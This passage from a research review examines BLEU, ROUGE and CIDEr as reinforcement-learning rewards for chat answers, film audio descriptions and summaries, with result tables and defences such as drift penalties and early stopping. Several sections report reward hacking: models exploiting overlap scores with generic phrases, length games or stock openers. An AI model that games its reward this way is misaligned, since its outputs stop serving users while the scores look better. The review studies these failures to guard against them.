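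Broken endings and endless repetition did not become widespread again, but the 3B model developed a new habit of starting answers with "Certainly!" and did so more than half the time. Fewer than 1% of the references contain that phrase, so BLEU can't have rewarded it much. The version trained with the reward model started 70.6% of its answers with "Sure!". Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplifies slight preferences the model already had.

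### When the references are worse than the model

Yapei Chang, the first author of the BLEU study, also worked on a study with a much less encouraging result. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, trained models to answer open questions and follow instructions, with references averaging 185 words. They compared four rewards:

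- ROUGE-L.
- BERTScore.
- PrefBERT, their own scorer, a small network with 150 million parameters that compares an answer with its reference. It learned from 19,000 answers with quality ratings from 1 to 5.
- A general reward model with 3 billion parameters, which needs no reference.

The table shows results for a 3B model. GPT-4 rated answers to the whole test set from 1 to 5, and four of the authors rated answers to 150 prompts on the same scale.

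| Training | GPT-4 rating | Human rating | Words per answer | Repeated 2-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 | 4.7% |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 | 8.6% |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 | 4.6% |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 | 4.3% |
| General reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 | 4.2% |
| Imitation | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 | 8.3% |

Training with ROUGE-L as the reward nearly doubled repetition in the model's answers. GPT-4 rated these answers below the starting model's, while people rated them slightly above. PrefBERT's advantage over ROUGE-L in human ratings is hard to determine because PrefBERT's reported overall rating of 3.36 is lower than its ratings on all three test collections (3.55, 3.6 and 3.5). People rated answers from training with the general reward model below those from training with ROUGE-L or BERTScore. The general reward model had led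 to answers of 710 words, a length that raised GPT-4's ratings but annoyed the human raters.

An overlap reward pulls a model towards the references, which helps only if they are better than the model's own answers. The imitation row suggests that this is why ROUGE-L helped so little. Training directly on the references lowered the GPT-4 rating by a full point, so they were probably worse than what the model could already write. Many were Reddit users' answers or the output of an older OpenAI model, and the starting model was already a finished chat model. The BLEU experiments began with models that had little or no chat training, and both imitation and the BLEU reward raised their scores.

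This explanation is partly conjecture because it relies on comparing two studies that differ in several other ways. Two tests within the BLEU study support it, though both used the 7B model and only 1,000 prompts.

The first varied the difficulty of the prompts. Training on prompts where the model's answers already had high BLEU scores lowered the benchmark average slightly, from the starting model's 34.3 to 33.4. Training on randomly chosen prompts instead raised it to 40.7, and training on the hardest prompts, where the model's answers were furthest from the references, raised it to 45.3.

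The second test varied the references:

| References | Benchmark average |
|---|---|
| Original mix of human and model answers | 45.3 |
| Five per prompt, from the original mix and four models | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

References from Gemini, one of the strongest models on the list, brought almost no gain, probably because they were too long. Gemini's answers averaged 670 tokens, but the model in training could write at most 512. Even an answer of the maximum length would lose about a quarter of its score to BLEU's penalty for short texts, so the model could gain more from writing longer answers than from choosing better content. A good reference for an overlap reward must therefore be accurate and close to the length and form the model should produce.

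### ROUGE and CIDEr for film descriptions

Audio description tells blind and low-vision audiences what is happening on screen. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *READ More than What You See*, trained vision-language models for this task with GRPO and a hybrid reward:

$$R = R_{\text{ROUGE}} + 0.08\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{length}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{coherence}}$$

$R_{\text{ROUGE}}$ is the average of three ROUGE scores against the human description. The length term rewards a description within four words of the human description's length. For the coherence term, a small language model trained on film descriptions estimates how probable the new description is given the preceding ones. The estimate leaves out runs of three or four words copied from those preceding descriptions. Only descriptions with a ROUGE score of at least 0.12 can earn the coherence bonus, which goes to the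 two most coherent of eight samples.

Each description is a single sentence that has to fit between lines of dialogue. The narration of a whole film is long, but the reward scores only one sentence at a time, so this system avoids most of the problems that length causes for overlap metrics.

On a test set from ten films, training with the full reward raised CIDEr from 30.8 after imitation to 40.0, and raised a score for describing the right actions from 33.3 to 36.1. The untrained model had scored higher on actions, at 38.0, which Fang and colleagues attribute to its long, detailed output being more likely to include the right verb.

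They also replaced ROUGE with CIDEr in the reward and tested both versions on a second set of films. In the table, "right match" is the share of descriptions that were closer to their own reference than to the references for neighbouring clips. A language model gave the grades, from 1 to 5.

| Reward | CIDEr | Actions | Right match | Model grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE, no coherence term | 32.4 | 32.1 | 36.5% | 3.01 |
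| CIDEr, no coherence term | 35.1 | 31.9 | 37.4% | 3.05 |
| ROUGE with coherence term | 33.7 | **34.9** | **38.0%** | **3.24** |
| CIDEr with coherence term | **35.8** | 33.1 | 37.7% | 3.17 |

With the coherence term, training on CIDEr gave a higher CIDEr score, but training on ROUGE gave better results on the other three measures. Fang and colleagues suggest that CIDEr requires exact matches with informative phrases, while ROUGE lets the model reword a description more freely to fit the context.

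Without the coherence term, however, ROUGE had almost no such advantage. CIDEr was slightly better on matching and on the model's grade, and even produced a higher ROUGE-L score (17.0 against 16.5). The scale of the rewards may also explain ROUGE's advantage. The researchers chose the small weights to suit ROUGE, and the paper doesn't mention adjusting them for CIDEr, whose scores usually vary more. Without such an adjustment, the same coherence bonus would have less influence when combined with CIDEr. The differences are also small, and nobody asked listeners to rate the descriptions.

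*Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) reports a similar result from comparing overlap metrics as rewards for a model that answers questions about speech. The model did best on whichever metric it was trained on, usually at the expense of the others. Training on BLEU gave the best average score, but that average covers only automatic metrics.

### Does a second reward term protect the first?

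The film experiments give the clearest evidence that an overlap metric can still work as a reward for long text. When Fang and colleagues removed the length term, the model wrote short, generic descriptions and its action score fell from 35.4 to 28.1. Its BLEU-1 score, which measures single-word matches, rose from 21.6 to 24.1 and so did not reflect the decline.

An extra reward term can help or hurt, depending on its design. Without the coherence term, the share of right matches was 36.5%. Adding the term with both safeguards, the ROUGE threshold and the rule against copying, raised the share to 38.0%. Adding it with only the threshold lowered the share to 34.7%, and adding it with only the copying rule lowered it to 35.7%.

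For chat answers, Chang and colleagues combined BLEU with a learned reward model. The combination matched human choices better than either score alone, but it worked slightly worse as a training reward. The model trained with the combination averaged 43.9, compared with 45.3 for training with BLEU alone and 44.1 for training with the reward model alone. These differences may be due to chance, but the results don't show that combining the scores helped.

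### How hard can training push?

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tested ROUGE without using it to train the model. They had a pretrained OpenAI model write many summaries of the same Reddit post and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score. People then compared it with a human-written summary. All the candidates were ordinary samples from the same unchanged model, so unstable training can't explain a bad choice.

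The more candidates there are, the harder this method pushes on the metric. For $N$ candidates, the distance between the chosen texts and the model's usual output (the KL divergence) is

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

This is 1.2 for 8 candidates and 6.6 for 2,048, the most they tried. With ROUGE, quality peaked at a smaller $N$ and a substantially lower level than with reward models trained on human choices. The summaries had at most 48 tokens, so ROUGE can fail this way even on short texts from a fluent model.

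ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It matched human preferences on about 57% of pairs from models trained by imitation, but only about 50% of pairs from a model trained on human feedback, no better than guessing. A year earlier, *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) reported that ROUGE was barely able to identify the individual summaries that people liked.

This weakens the argument that stronger models make overlap metrics usable as rewards. A strong model does write whole sentences, and both chat studies had better results with the larger of two related models. Training with BLEU as the reward raised the 7B Qwen model's score by 10.3 points and the 3B model's by 3.7, while training with ROUGE-L lowered GPT-4's rating of a 1.5B model by 0.59 and of the 3B model by 0.22. But once a model writes well, word overlap can't reliably rank its samples by the differences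 that remain.

Stopping training early is one defence, and the film experiments support it. When Fang and colleagues trained for longer, CIDEr, ROUGE-L and BLEU kept rising while the scores for actions and right matches fell. They call this reward hacking, because the model increasingly relied on common words and generic phrases. The BLEU study fits this pattern less clearly. Its 7B model was slightly better when trained on 1,000 hard prompts than on 5,000.

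Another defence is a penalty for drift from the starting model, like the one in GRPO. Stiennon and colleagues built it into the reward:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the learned reward for summary $y$ of post $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A summary loses reward if the model in training assigns it a much higher probability than the starting model does. With a strong penalty, the summaries improved. As the penalty weakened, they got worse, until higher predicted reward corresponded to lower human preference.

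That test used a learned reward. The film system also has a drift penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, but its paper doesn't compare different values. It is reasonable to expect the penalty to help with BLEU or ROUGE too, but this is conjecture.

### What an overlap score saves

Scoring answers with BLEU instead of a reward model saves little time. The BLEU program that Chang and colleagues used in training takes 4.8 milliseconds per answer, and a faster one takes 0.8, while their 8B reward model takes 39. One training run scores 40,000 answers, which would take about 3 minutes with the slower BLEU program and 26 minutes with the reward model if each scored one answer at a time. All the training experiments in the paper took 1,357 GPU hours. Avoiding the collection of human preferences can save far more time, since Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of hours of labellers' work.

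Judge models need much more compute during training than overlap metrics do. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7B model to write research reports, with a 72B judge and eight sampled reports per question. In its tournaments, the judge compares two reports at a time and the winner advances.

| How the judge scores reports | Judge calls per question | Training time | Benchmark score |
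|---|---|---|---|
| Each report alone (average of five methods) | 8 | 11.5 hours | 39.0 |
| Three tournaments | 21 | 67.8 hours | 52.3 |
| Every possible pair | 28 | 88.6 hours | 46.3 |

The comparisons that used more compute led to better reports here, although the same judge model also graded the benchmark. An overlap reward would avoid judge calls but require a reference report for every question.

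Chang and colleagues paid $237 for Claude's reference answers to their 50,000 prompts, less than half of what RubiCap's checklists cost for the same number of pictures. The saving is greatest where references already exist, as with radiologists' reports and published film descriptions.
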